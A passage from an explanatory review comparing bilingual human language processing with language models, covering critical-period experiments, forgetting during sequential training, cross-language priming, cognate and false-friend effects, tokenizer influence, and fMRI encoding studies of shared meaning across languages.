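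Models that started English late learned it about as well as the interleaved models or better, whereas a critical period should have made them worse at it. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sequential model can overwrite its German as it learns English, while an interleaved model has to keep both. When Constantinescu and colleagues kept the first language in the training data during the second stage, GPT-2 learned English less well than in plain sequential training, but RoBERTa learned it better. So there is no clear sign that a late start alone makes models worse at English.

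The models also forgot much more than people do. Those that learned English first and then German or Finnish lost almost all their English unless the second stage also included English text. In a separate experiment, the models lost much of their first language even after 48 passes through each language. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) found a similar result for models that learn from recorded speech, which tended to lose more accuracy if they had trained longer on the first language.

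Constantinescu and colleagues next made the models less able to change after they had learned the first language. During the second stage, they added a penalty to the error $E_2$ on the second language:

$$E(\theta) = E_2(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is one of the model's weights, $\theta_i^*$ is its value at the end of the first stage, and $F_i$ measures how much the first language depends on that weight. The formula leaves out a constant. With a large $\lambda$, the model kept its first language but hardly learned the second, and with a small $\lambda$ it did the reverse. At intermediate values, it kept part of the first language and learned the second less well than usual, which broadly resembles what happens in people.

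A single loss of flexibility can therefore produce both effects seen in people. This is not strong evidence that it does so in people, because the penalty is designed to prevent forgetting and the researchers chose $\lambda$ so that the models ended up about equally good at both languages.

A later start often means less exposure for models as well. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, 2026) trained each model on one of 15 first languages and added English after 0, 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of 64,000 steps, with both languages present from then on. If half of the text from that point was English, it made up 50%, 37.5%, 25% or 12.5% of the total.

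The researchers counted the grammar questions that a model trained only on English got right and the bilingual model got wrong. When training included English from the start, the number of these errors correlated only weakly with how much the first language's grammar differed from that of English (0.37, which could be chance). When English was introduced latest, the correlation was 0.74. The first language's grammar therefore mattered more with a late start, but either the delay or the smaller amount of English could explain this. Constantinescu and colleagues kept the amount of English constant and found no clear effect of language similarity on grammar scores without the penalty, so the amount may well matter more than the delay.

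### Shared grammar after 600 steps

Arnett and colleagues measured how soon a second language begins to share grammar with the first. In English one can say "The cook shows a hat to the boxer" or "The cook shows the boxer a hat", and Dutch offers a similar choice. People who have just read one of these structures in Dutch are more likely to use the matching one in English, an effect known as structural priming. To test a model, the researchers give it a sentence in one language and compute how probable version $A$ of a sentence in the other language is relative to both versions:

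$$\frac{P(A)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

The model shows priming if this number is higher after a sentence with the structure of $A$ than after one with the structure of $B$.

Researchers trained 16 small models on English paired with Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek. For the first 64,000 steps, each model saw only its first language. Priming between languages appeared as early as 600 steps after the second language began, when the model had seen about 4.9 million tokens of it, less than a twentieth of the human-scale amount. The new language seems to have connected quickly to grammar the model had already learned, without a long period of having a separate grammar.

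The models also exposed a problem in research on people. Psychologists usually find stronger priming from L1 to L2 than in the other direction, but the L2 in their experiments is nearly always English. In the models, priming was stronger into English whichever language came first. An effect that psychologists have attributed to the order of learning may therefore come from English itself, perhaps because its grammar relies so heavily on word order. (Stray English in the other languages' training text could also have contributed.)

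Half of the models were trained only on the second language in the second stage, and they lost most of their ability to predict text in the first. Priming still occurred in all the Dutch and Spanish models, though more weakly, and it was less consistent in the Polish and Greek ones. A model can apparently keep some of the grammar that two languages share even after losing most of its ability in one of them.

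### Disappearing from the output before disappearing from the model

Adoptees' traces of Korean also have a counterpart in models. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on English and French and then on English alone. The model almost stopped writing French well before 100 steps of English-only training. To check whether it still processed French, they compared its hidden states for French sentences with those for the same sentences in scrambled order. The two sets became much more alike only after about 100 steps. The model recovered French almost immediately if French text returned before that point, but much more slowly if it returned later.

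Luo and colleagues explain the delay by how training changes the weights. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, which sets the size of each change. A consistent pressure to stop writing French pushes the weights in the same direction each time, so they move a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. Random variation between batches of text pushes them in different directions, and they drift only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a distance $d$ is therefore

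$$\text{consistent pressure: } \frac{d}{\eta} \qquad\qquad \text{random drift: } \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

If drift causes the deeper forgetting, tripling the learning rate should make the output change 3 times sooner and the knowledge disappear 9 times sooner. Luo and colleagues found this pattern at three learning rates in models trained on an artificial grammar. They don't report the same test for French, so the explanation is less certain there.

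Plantinga and colleagues imitated adoption more closely. They trained speech-recognition models on German, for example, and then switched them abruptly to French. After 4,000 updates, accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9%, about the same as with shuffled input (25.4%). When they trained the models on German again, the models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models trained only on French. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models switched from English to French, so the advantage came mostly from the earlier training on German rather than from training on just any earlier language.

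Replacing the first four of the 12 encoder layers with those of a model trained only on French reduced the advantage most. These layers process sounds before the model identifies phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another. The result fits fairly well with the findings on Korean adoptees in Sweden, whose advantage was limited to sounds.

### What exposure alone can explain

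Models whose capacity to learn stays the same also lose an early language after its use stops, and then relearn its sounds faster. These effects therefore do not require a maturing brain, and neither does the sharing of grammar between a first language and a later one.

Ordinary models do not reproduce two other human effects. People who start learning a language late usually end up less proficient, and adults who leave their country usually keep their first language. Both effects seem to require some loss of flexibility, but biology may not be the only possible cause. In earlier research, learning alone made much smaller networks harder to change. Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that newer models may have so much spare capacity that learning no longer has this effect. Their results show that a successful learner does not have to develop a critical period, but leave open whether people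 develop one through experience.

Plantinga and colleagues argue that experience should be the default explanation for critical-period effects. This is reasonable for the traces of a lost language but less convincing for late learners, because the models in their study that started learning French late had no lasting disadvantage. These models eventually recognised French as well as models that had learned only French (93.6% against 93.7%).

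Exposure may also partly explain the difference in forgetting. An emigrant can still talk to themselves, dream or read in their first language, while a sequentially trained model gets no more text in its first language once training moves to the second. Researchers could train a model on German, then on English with one German sentence for every thousand English ones, and measure how much German it retains. If that little German were enough to prevent most of the forgetting, there would be much less need for a biological explanation of why adults retain their first language better than models do.

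Most of these experiments measured grammar or sounds, and none measured the route from a word to its meaning. Arnett and colleagues have published checkpoints from throughout training for both language orders, which researchers could use to test whether a model depends on words from the language it learned first, as the Revised Hierarchical Model would predict. But the models that keep both languages are trained on three times as much of the first as of the second, so a fair test would also need models trained on equal amounts of each. Those models would probably also need to be larger, since models of this size may translate too poorly to show which route they use.

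## Is the other language active when only one is in use?

A bilingual person's first language seems to stay active while they read in their second. Brysbaert and Duyck, arguing against the Revised Hierarchical Model, pointed out that similarly spelled words from the other language affect how quickly people recognise a word. Psychologists call this non-selective access. The best-known account of it is BIA+, the successor to the Bilingual Interactive Activation model. Several recent studies have looked for similar effects in language models, and their results depend a good deal on how the models divide text into tokens.

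### How BIA+ recognises a word

*The architecture of the bilingual word recognition system* (Dijkstra and Van Heuven, 2002) proposes BIA+, a model in which a reader has a network of linked units for letters, words, sounds, meanings and languages. When a Dutch–English bilingual reads "work", each letter excites every word that has the same letter in the same position, and inhibits the others. This activates "work", similarly spelled English words such as "cork" and "word", and similarly spelled Dutch words such as "werk" (work) and "vork" (fork). The active words then suppress one another, whatever their language, until one wins. They also activate their sounds, their meanings and a node for their language.

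In the original BIA model, the English node could suppress Dutch words. BIA+ drops this suppression because information about a word's language seems to arrive too late to help much in recognising the word. Each word sends its activation to a single language node, but that node would have to divide its activation among thousands of words. In BIA+, instructions and expectations affect only a separate system for choosing a response. BIA+ therefore gives a reader much less control over the unused language than Green's model gives a speaker.

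Two experiments from the 1990s support the claim that words compete across languages. In one, Dutch–English bilinguals recognised English words more slowly if the words had many Dutch neighbours, but people who knew only English did not. In the other, French–English bilinguals saw a word for 57 milliseconds before the word they had to judge. Seeing "real" before "heal" slowed proficient bilinguals by 28 milliseconds, and seeing the French "beau" before "beam" slowed them by 43. Such results are part of the evidence against the idea that bilinguals store each language's words separately.

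BIA+ also predicts that L1 words influence the reading of L2 words more than the other way around. People have usually met L2 words less often, so these words become active more slowly, which gives L1 words more time to have an effect.

### Cognates and false friends

Bilinguals usually recognise cognates faster than comparable words that exist in only one language. Dutch speakers who know English, for example, respond faster to "tomaat" even though the English spelling is "tomato". In a study of French–Spanish bilinguals, the advantage was larger for pairs that differ in the last letter, such as "texte" and "texto", than for pairs that differ in the middle, such as "usuel" and "usual". BIA+ predicts a larger advantage when words overlap more, but its current links between letters and words don't explain why the position of the difference matters.

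False friends can be faster or slower than control words. Dijkstra and colleagues tested this in 1998 by asking Dutch–English bilinguals to accept any string of letters that was a word in either language. The results depended on how common the false friend was in each language:

| Frequency in English | Frequency in Dutch | Response compared with control words |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 9 ms faster |
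| High | High | 12 ms faster |
| Low | High | 22 ms slower |
| Low | Low | 28 ms slower |

If "brand" (Dutch for "fire") had one entry for both languages, its English and Dutch frequencies should add up, and people should recognise it faster than any control word. Dijkstra and Van Heuven conclude that false friends more likely have two entries, which compete. Two entries can also explain the small advantages, because people can respond to whichever entry they recognise first. Suppose recognising an entry takes either 500 or 700 milliseconds, with equal probability and independently of the other entry. A word with one entry then takes 600 milliseconds on average, but a word with two takes 700 only when both are slow, so its average is 550. Competition between the entries can cancel or reverse this gain.

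Competition has a larger effect when people must respond to words from only one language. In another experiment, Dutch–English bilinguals had to respond to Dutch words and ignore English ones. They failed to respond to about 25% of the false friends that were rare in Dutch, even though Dutch was their native language. This suggests that they could not simply switch English off.

Context can reduce the influence of the other language. German speakers responded faster to "poison" after reading the English word "gift", because "Gift" means poison in German, but this effect disappeared when "gift" came at the end of a sentence about a present. However, reading "court" in a sentence about a lawyer still sped up responses to "meal", because the German word for a law court, "Gericht", can also mean a meal. "Court" and "Gericht" are not similar in spelling, so the activation seems to have passed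 from the English word to its translation.

BIA+ does not explain how people produce translations. *Towards a localist–connectionist model of word translation* (2012) introduced Multilink to explain this and to cover people at different levels of proficiency. In *Multilink*, Dijkstra, Wahl and colleagues (2018) combined basic assumptions of BIA+ and the Revised Hierarchical Model in a program that recognises, names and translates words. Its results correlated more closely with human data than those of BIA+. Multilink is thus the kind of model Brysbaert and Duyck called for, one that makes numerical predictions.

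### Hidden Chinese words in English reading

In 2007, Thierry and Wu tested whether people activate translations when nothing in the experiment is in their first language. Chinese–English bilinguals saw or heard two English words and decided whether their meanings were related. Some pairs, such as "train" and "ham", had Chinese translations that share a syllable ("huo che" and "huo tui"). The participants did not notice the shared syllable, and it did not affect their reaction times. But it reduced their N400, a negative voltage at the scalp that peaks roughly 400 milliseconds after a word and is smaller when the word is easier to process. English speakers who knew no Chinese did not show the effect. Thierry and Wu concluded that the bilinguals had unconsciously translated the words.

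Costa, Pannunzi and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *Do bilinguals automatically activate their native language when they are not using it?* (2016). When a Chinese speaker first learns "train", the word activates "huo che", which activates the similar "huo tui", which activates "ham". Connections between words that are active together become stronger, so "train" and "ham" end up directly linked. Years later, reading "train" could activate "ham" without activating any Chinese words.

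They built a model of six words (train, ham, apple and their translations) to show that this could work. The activation $a_i$ of each word is its outside input $x_i$ plus what it receives from the other words:

$$a_i = x_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\, a_j$$

During training on "train", that word gets an input of 40, "huo che" gets 15 and the others get 4. At the start, the only connection is between "huo che" and "huo tui", with a strength of 0.12. It raises the activation of "huo tui" to about 5.9, while "pin guo" (apple) stays at 4. As the translation links develop, some of this extra activation reaches "ham". After training, Costa and colleagues removed the influence of Chinese, as they described it, and found that "train" still activated "ham" more than "apple".

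In *Found in translation*, Oppenheim, Wu and Thierry (2018) obtained the code and found that it had removed only the connections from English to Chinese, so "huo che" still received its own input and could still activate "ham". The difference between "ham" and "apple" was 0.37 standard deviations with Chinese intact, but it fell to 0.046 when they cut the connections in both directions and stopped stimulating "huo che". An experiment would need about $(0.37/0.046)^2 \approx 65$ times as many observations to detect the smaller difference. In Thierry and Wu's data, by contrast, the hidden repetition changed the N400 by about 1 microvolt, compared with about 2 for a real relation in meaning.

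Oppenheim and colleagues also object that connections in the model can only grow stronger. Learners have no use for a link between "train" and "ham", so a model that could also weaken connections should gradually lose it unless activation of Chinese kept strengthening it. Costa and colleagues accept that such links might fade. Their account is still possible, and they claimed only that the data do not rule it out. But continued activation of Chinese now seems the better explanation, because their account requires links to stay strong for years without being useful.

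Later experiments have strengthened the basic finding but have not settled the dispute. *Electrophysiological dynamics of Chinese phonology during visual word recognition in Chinese-English bilinguals* reports that hidden repetition also made responses faster, perhaps because the experiment included more such trials. Yang, Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Bilingual Brains Learn to Use L2 Alliterations Covertly like Poets*, found an effect in the other direction. When advanced learners of English read pairs of Chinese words, the N400 changed if the English translations began with the same sound. Both accounts can explain this result, since Costa and colleagues had noted that learning a second language might also leave links in the first.

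### English words inside a model

Thierry and Wu's effect must come from the form of the Chinese words, either during the task or during learning, because "train" and "ham" are unrelated in meaning. In a somewhat similar result, the logit lens finds English words when a model reads and writes Chinese, even though the text doesn't require English. But the lens may rank "flower" highly just because the hidden state represents the concept FLOWER.

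A closer test would use French words whose English translations share a token. Suppose a model's vocabulary splits "butterfly" into "butter" and "fly". If the English form is active, reading "papillon" (butterfly) should make "beurre" (butter) more probable than an equally common word whose meaning is just as unrelated to butterflies. Researchers could then remove the direction for the token "butter" from the middle layers. If the effect disappeared, the model would be using the English form as it reads; otherwise, the effect would look more like the direct link that Costa and colleagues propose. Psychologists cannot make the same comparison in people because they cannot switch off a person's Chinese.

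### Four vocabularies for Dutch and English

Researchers can also give models the cognate and false-friend tests directly. In *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 300 million tokens of Dutch and 100 million of English. The training went through the text twice, with Dutch before English each time, to imitate a Dutch speaker who learns English later.

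A model starts by representing each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that doesn't depend on the surrounding text. If Dutch and English share one token for "winter", sentences in both languages train the same embedding. The researchers could instead give the word a separate token in each language. They classified 2,806 forms as cognates or loan words and 511 as false friends, and trained models with four different vocabularies.

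They then measured how predictable the words were in sentences from two studies of Dutch–English readers. The measure was surprisal, which is lower for more predictable words:

$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{context})$$

For example, they compared "winter" with "prison" after "The residents dislike the". The results were as follows:

| Forms that share an embedding | Cognates compared with controls | False friends compared with controls |
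|---|---|---|
| All forms that exist in both languages | More predictable | More predictable |
| Cognates and loan words | More predictable | No reliable difference |
| False friends | No reliable difference | More predictable |
| Only names and punctuation | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| *Human readers* | *Faster* | *No reliable difference* |

The models otherwise represented the two languages separately. Their representations of the text before "winter" differed between Dutch and English sentences with every vocabulary. A word's own representations in the two languages were more alike if it had a shared embedding, whether or not it meant the same thing in both.

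The only models that matched the human pattern were those that shared embeddings only for cognates and loan words. But the researchers had in effect told these models which words were cognates, which a person has to learn. Škrjanec and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot be how people come to read cognates faster. The match is also weaker than it sounds, because half of it is the absence of an effect for false friends. The human study of false friends used sentences in the readers' first language, where BIA+ predicts less influence from the other language. Slower reading of false friends in second-language sentences would be harder for the models to match.

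The advantage of a shared embedding seems to come largely from extra training. The embedding for "brand" is trained on both Dutch and English text, while the embedding for a word that exists only in Dutch is trained on Dutch alone. With shared embeddings, false friends had about 2.6 bits less surprisal than controls, which makes them roughly six times as probable. After the researchers controlled for the words' frequency in both languages, the difference fell to about 1.2 bits and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that frequency explains most of the advantage, but something else may contribute, since about half the difference remained.

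These results also show that a cognate advantage alone is poor evidence that a model resembles a bilingual reader. Several earlier studies found that bilingual models predict cognates more easily, just as bilingual people read them faster. But those models usually shared every overlapping form between languages, which makes false friends easier to predict too.

### When models judge words by their spelling

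Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty (2025), in *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*, asked five models whether an English word and a Spanish, French or German word had the same meaning. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger current models may do much better. These are the percentages of correct answers for three of them:

| Model | Cognates | Translations with different forms | False friends |
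|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 99.4 | 65.1 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3 | 94.6 | 72.5 | 24.9 |
| Llama-3.1 | 94.2 | 71.6 | 29.1 |

Of the other two models, Llama-2 was correct on 83% of the cognates and 55% of the false friends, while BLOOMZ's answer was nearly always that the meanings were different.

Tanwar and colleagues compare these results to the human cognate advantage. A simpler explanation is that the models tend to answer "same" when two words look alike, which is right for cognates and wrong for false friends. When the two words had identical spellings, every model except BLOOMZ got 100% of the cognates right and at most 9% of the false friends. A program that compared only spelling would get all of these cognates right and all of the false friends wrong. The models' mistake is more like a learner wrongly guessing a word's meaning from its form than a fluent reader who knows both meanings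 being slowed by a few milliseconds.

Shared tokens are a likely source of the error. On average, false friends shared 32% to 40% of their tokens, cognates 22% to 30%, and other translations less than 3%. Similarly, early in training, models copy shared tokens before they can translate. But the words that share more tokens are also spelled more alike, so the test cannot separate the two effects.

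In a second task, the models chose between two definitions of a word, and cognates had no advantage. But this task may be a poor measure of knowledge of meanings. Llama-2 was right only about 20% of the time for English words and 68% for French ones, although English is its dominant language. Guessing would give 50%, so the low English score probably reflects how it answered the questions.

A third task put false friends into sentences in the wrong language. For example, Llama-3.1 was given an English sentence about a floating balloon, with "balloon" replaced by the Spanish "balón" (ball). When Spanish, French or German words appeared in English sentences, the model used the English meaning, which fitted the sentence, in 60% to 69% of cases. When English words appeared in sentences in the other languages, it still used the English meaning 62% of the time, although the other language's meaning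 fitted better. English, the dominant language, therefore influenced the weaker languages more than they influenced it, as BIA+ predicts for people.

### Predicting how long people look at a word

Issam, Winther and Frank (2026), in *Bilingual Language Models Capture Cross-Linguistic Influence in Second-Language Reading*, tested models on ordinary reading instead of selected words. They used eye movements from speakers of 11 other languages who read the same 12 English texts, with native English readers as a control group. For each of the 11 languages, they trained four bilingual models that began training on English at different times, and one model on English alone. They tested whether a model trained on Turkish and English, for example, predicts a Turkish speaker's reading times better than a model trained on English and some other language.

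To find out, they put the surprisals from both models into one statistical analysis and measured how much each improved the fit (the log-likelihood) beyond the other. An improvement of more than 1.92 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The average improvements were:

| Reading measure | Model with the reader's first language | Model with another first language |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the word | 1.07 | 1.33 |
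| All looks before leaving the word for the first time | 3.23 | 1.78 |
| Time until the eyes move past the word, including looking back | 3.32 | 1.69 |
| All looks at the word | 6.53 | 4.00 |

The reader's own first language helped in every measure except the first look. Issam and colleagues take this as evidence that the first language mainly affects later processing, such as fitting a word into the sentence. In the later measures, the bilingual models' advantage over the English-only model was largest for readers of intermediate proficiency and nearly disappeared for the most advanced. This would be expected if beginners make little use of context and advanced readers rely less on their first language.

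The effects are small, and much of the improvement is not specific to the reader's language. When all looks at the word were counted, the model with the wrong first language for the reader made a significant difference in 64% of the comparisons, against 77% for the model with the right one. Two imperfect estimates of how predictable a word is often do better together than either alone. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the differences may come from chance variation in training.

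### How much depends on the tokenizer

A tokenizer divides text into tokens. Issam and colleagues built a separate one for each pair of languages, so a Turkish–English model may also divide English words differently from a German–English one. To check whether this explained the advantage of the matching language, they repeated the comparison with English-only models, which used the same tokenizers but were not trained on the other language. The advantage was generally larger in the bilingual models, so the way the tokenizers split English words is unlikely to explain all of it.

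A second check compares readers by the script of their first language. For readers whose first language uses the Latin alphabet, the matching model already had an advantage in the measure of looks before the eyes first left the word. For readers of other scripts, the advantage appeared only in the two later measures. BIA+ would attribute this delay to the lack of shared letters. A similar explanation could apply to the models, because languages in different scripts share few word tokens. But some advantage still appeared in the later measures, so the influence of a first language probably does not depend entirely on shared tokens.

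The cognate advantage in the Dutch–English models disappeared when the researchers gave each language its own tokens, so it seems to be mostly a product of the tokenizer. In BIA+, the advantage begins with letters, so "tomaat" can activate "tomato" in proportion to how much of their spelling they share. In a language model, the overlap depends on where the tokenizer splits the two words, and they may share no tokens.

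Researchers could avoid this problem by training bilingual models on text split into single letters. They would not have to decide which words share an embedding, and the model would have to learn from context that "winter" means the same in Dutch and English while "brand" does not. If the model processed cognates more easily than control words, near-cognates such as "tomaat" somewhat more easily, and false friends in English sentences less easily, the resemblance to human readers would be much harder to attribute to the tokenizer.

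## What do brain recordings show about meaning across languages?

Brain recordings could give more direct evidence about meaning than reaction times and reading times do. If "horse" and the Dutch "paard" produce similar patterns of activity, the similarity is unlikely to come from their sounds, so it may well come from the concept HORSE.

Brain recordings can help answer whether a bilingual person's brain uses the same code for meanings in both languages, and whether people who speak different languages use similar codes. These questions could have different answers. For example, a Dutch speaker who understands the English word "horse" through the Dutch word "paard" would have one code for both words, but a Korean speaker's brain might still represent horses quite differently.

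Most of the studies use fMRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. A scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons.

### Recognising "horse" after training on "paard"

Correia, Formisano and colleagues (2014), in *Brain-based translation*, scanned ten Dutch speakers with good English while they listened to the words for bull, duck, horse and shark in both languages. Participants heard each word 24 times per language, spoken by three people. The researchers trained a decoder, a program that classifies patterns of brain activity, to distinguish two words in one language, such as "paard" and "eend". They then tested it on the translations, "horse" and "duck", where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They repeated this for every pair of words, from Dutch to English and from English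 to Dutch, using one small sphere of voxels at a time.

Decoding accuracy across languages was reliably above 50% in several regions, including the left anterior temporal lobe. Many researchers consider this area a hub for meaning, partly because damage there can make people lose their knowledge of what words mean. Decoding within one language worked in more areas, probably because words in the same language also differ in sound. Sound can't easily explain the result across languages, since a word and its translation had no phonemes in common by the researchers' measure.

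The result shows that the patterns for the two languages have something in common. It doesn't show that researchers could read a word from a scan, because a decoder can be reliably above chance and still be wrong nearly half the time. Since only four animals were used, the common part might be fairly crude, such as the difference in size between a horse and a duck.

The decoder may instead have recognised the Dutch word. Participants may have silently translated "horse" into "paard", much as Thierry and Wu's bilinguals seem to have translated words without noticing. fMRI is too slow to show whether the meaning or the translation came first. However, *Neurocognitive mechanisms supporting the generalization of concepts across languages* (2021) identifies how deeply people process words as a key factor in whether brain patterns carry over between languages. An automatic link from "horse" to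 "paard" should depend less on depth, so this finding is some evidence for a shared concept.

The shared patterns do not seem to be in one place. In *Neural overlap of L1 and L2 semantic representations*, Van de Putte, De Baene and colleagues (2018) could tell which concept Dutch–French bilinguals were naming, reading or hearing in one language from their brain activity in the other, as with "maan" and "lune" (moon). The regions that allowed this differed between the three tasks, perhaps because each task activates a different part of the concept, such as the moon's appearance when people name a picture of it.

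### Different neurons, similar relations

Single-neuron recordings show something different from voxel data. *Bilingual brains use a shared neural map to translate meaning across languages* (Dolan, 2026) describes recordings from bilingual people's neurons in the hippocampus, a region best known for its role in memory. Each language had its own patterns of activity, but the relations between word meanings were similar in both. PsyPost quotes the study's lead author, Xinyuan Yan, as concluding that the brain "does not appear to rely on one-to-one translation cells".

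An invented example with two neurons shows how this can be compatible with the fMRI results. The numbers are firing rates relative to each neuron's average:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "paard" (horse) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "eend" (duck) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| "horse" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "duck" | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The patterns for the two animals are equally far apart in both languages, but a decoder trained on the Dutch words would rely on neuron 1 and perform at chance on the English ones. A voxel that sums the two neurons' activity has the same value for "paard" and "horse", so a decoder trained on the voxel's responses to Dutch words would work perfectly on English words. Decoding across languages from fMRI can therefore succeed even if each language uses separate neurons.

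Researchers can also directly compare the similarities among brain responses to different words in each language, without assuming that any neuron or voxel has the same role in both. Zinszer (2016) translated words between Chinese and English speakers by matching the similarities among one group's brain responses to those among the other's. *Sign and Speech Share Partially Overlapping Conceptual Representations* applied a similar comparison to hearing people who had used both a sign language and speech from an early age. The representations overlapped only partially, even for familiar fruit, animals and vehicles.

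### How researchers predict brain activity from text

An encoding model predicts brain activity from text, whereas a decoder predicts words from brain activity. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a typical encoding procedure in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*. They used brain scans of people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French, and gave the same text to a language model, multilingual BERT (mBERT). For each word, they took the 768 numbers in mBERT's hidden state at one layer.

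The scanner recorded the brain every two seconds, so the researchers had to convert a series of words into a series of scans. They placed each word's numbers at the moment the listener heard it, then spread them over the following seconds according to the usual delay in blood flow. This gives a list of numbers $x_t$ for each scan $t$. They then looked for weights $w$ that predict the activity $y_t$ of one brain region, by minimising

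$$\sum_t (y_t - w \cdot x_t)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, because a model with 768 weights fitted to roughly 2,500 scans could otherwise fit a lot of noise. The audiobook was split into nine runs of about ten minutes each. The researchers fitted the weights on eight runs and computed the correlation between predicted and measured activity on the ninth. They repeated this with each run as the test run, and the brain score is the average of the nine correlations.

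Brain scores from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on how much noise the researchers average away. Suppose that the part of the activity related to the text has variance $S$, the noise has variance $N$, and the researchers average $k$ recordings with independent noise. Even a perfect prediction can then score only

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{S}{S + N/k}}$$

If 99% of the variance in a single recording is noise, the highest possible correlation between a model's predictions and the data is 0.10 for one recording and 0.45 for an average of 25. A low correlation may therefore mean that the model is poor or that the recording is noisy.

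### Chinese and English meaning maps in one brain

Encoding models can test a much larger vocabulary than four animal words. For *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026), Chen and colleagues at Berkeley's Gallant Lab scanned English–Chinese bilinguals while they read stories in each language. They fitted a separate model for each voxel and language, with weights that show which meanings the voxel responds to. Across the whole cortex, the map of these weights was largely the same for both languages. Models fitted to one language also predicted responses to the other well.

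However, each language shifted the map in small but systematic ways. Let $w$ be a voxel's weights in Chinese and $w + \delta$ its weights in English. The response to a meaning $x$ then differs between the languages by

$$(w+\delta)\cdot x - w\cdot x = \delta \cdot x$$

This difference depends on a word's meaning, because adding a constant amount of activity to every English word would leave the weights the same in both languages. The difference therefore fits the distributed feature model, in which translations share only part of their meaning.

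The comparison represents Chinese and English words as numbers in a common space. The small shifts could also come from imperfect matching between the two sets of numbers, or from differences in how fluently people read each language. The large shared part is harder to explain away, and it is better evidence than the four-animal experiment because the stories covered many more meanings.

### Transfer between speakers of 21 languages

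Researchers have known for some time that different languages use the same parts of the brain. MIT News reported on brain scans of speakers of 45 languages, which showed that their language networks, the regions that respond to language, were essentially the same as those of English speakers. But the same regions could encode different languages differently. In November 2026, MIT announced a study of this possibility under the title *Many languages, one common neural code* (Veerakone, 2026).

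In the first part of *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain* (de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues, 2026), speakers of 12 languages listened to a short passage in their native language. The researchers fitted encoding models to predict activity in the brain's language network from the hidden states of 20 multilingual language models. They tested each encoding model either on the language it was fitted to or on one it had not been fitted to. An earlier summary, *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages* (de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues, 2025), describes this design.

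De Varda and colleagues report that, averaged over the 20 language models, the correlation between predicted and measured brain activity was about 0.23 within a language and 0.22 for a new language. These correlations correspond to about 5% of the variance in brain activity. Predictions transferred even between language families, and they transferred best with models that had similar hidden states for a sentence and its translation.

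In a stricter second test, De Varda and colleagues fitted encoding models to existing data, including three sets of scans from people who had read or heard English sentences or stories. They used these models to predict the responses of speakers of nine other languages who were listening to a different text. The predictions still worked, so the transfer can't depend on everyone following the same plot. Word length and frequency did not explain it either, and the researchers found no evidence that it depended on similar grammar or sounds. They concluded that the shared component is mainly meaning. The abstract of a preprint, *Multilingual Computational Models Capture a Shared Meaning Component*, is more cautious, describing a component that "appears to be related to a shared meaning space".

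The study is good evidence that similar properties of a text make the language network more or less active in many languages, but it does not show that each concept has the same pattern of activity across languages. The researchers averaged activity over all the voxels and regions of the network and over participants, which left a single number for each scan, measuring how active the whole network was. BOOK and LEMON might raise that number equally while producing quite different patterns.

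The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, who found the results compelling overall, raised further problems with the first version in *Open reviews* (2025):

- The encoding models for new languages had much more training data, since they were fitted to all the other languages together. With equal amounts of data, the gap between 0.23 and 0.22 might be wider.
- The researchers used English to locate each person's language network, which may have favoured voxels that respond to several languages.
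- They excluded participants whose responses did not correlate positively with those of others who had heard the same language.
- They compared the scores with those for randomised recordings. If they shuffled individual scans, they removed the slow changes that brain activity normally has, which makes the comparison too easy to pass.

De Varda and colleagues revised the paper before publication and may have dealt with some of these points. A more basic limitation is that the study's use of English required participants to know it, so the speakers of the other languages were also bilingual. Learning English might have made their brains' codes for meaning more alike, much as Belgian bilinguals' Dutch and French categories for household objects converged. A study of people who speak only one language would better test whether the codes are alike without that influence.

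Two other studies partly address the limits of averaging over the network. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, fitted encoding models to individual voxels. Across English, Chinese and French, models fitted to speakers of one language predicted the brain responses of people who heard the same story in another. Rea, writing for Carnegie Mellon University, describes a program that learned how the meanings of English sentences relate to patterns of brain activity, then used such patterns to recognise the meanings of Portuguese sentences. The Portuguese result is closer to evidence for a shared code, because the program had to distinguish one meaning from another.

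### Why good predictions may say little about processing

Yang and colleagues confirmed that language models predict brain activity in many of the same regions in English, Mandarin and French. They fitted a separate encoding model for each language, though, so this result concerns where prediction works and not whether the code is the same. Their main interest was in why it works. They tested four explanations:

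| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model's layers correspond to stages of processing in the brain | Deeper layers best predict regions for more complex processing | No consistent order in any language |
| The model takes account of context | mBERT scores higher than fixed word vectors | Fixed vectors scored as high or higher |
| The model and the brain both predict words | Scores follow how well each layer predicts words | They did not |
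| The model and the brain both compress information | Scores follow how compressed each layer's hidden states are | They did not |

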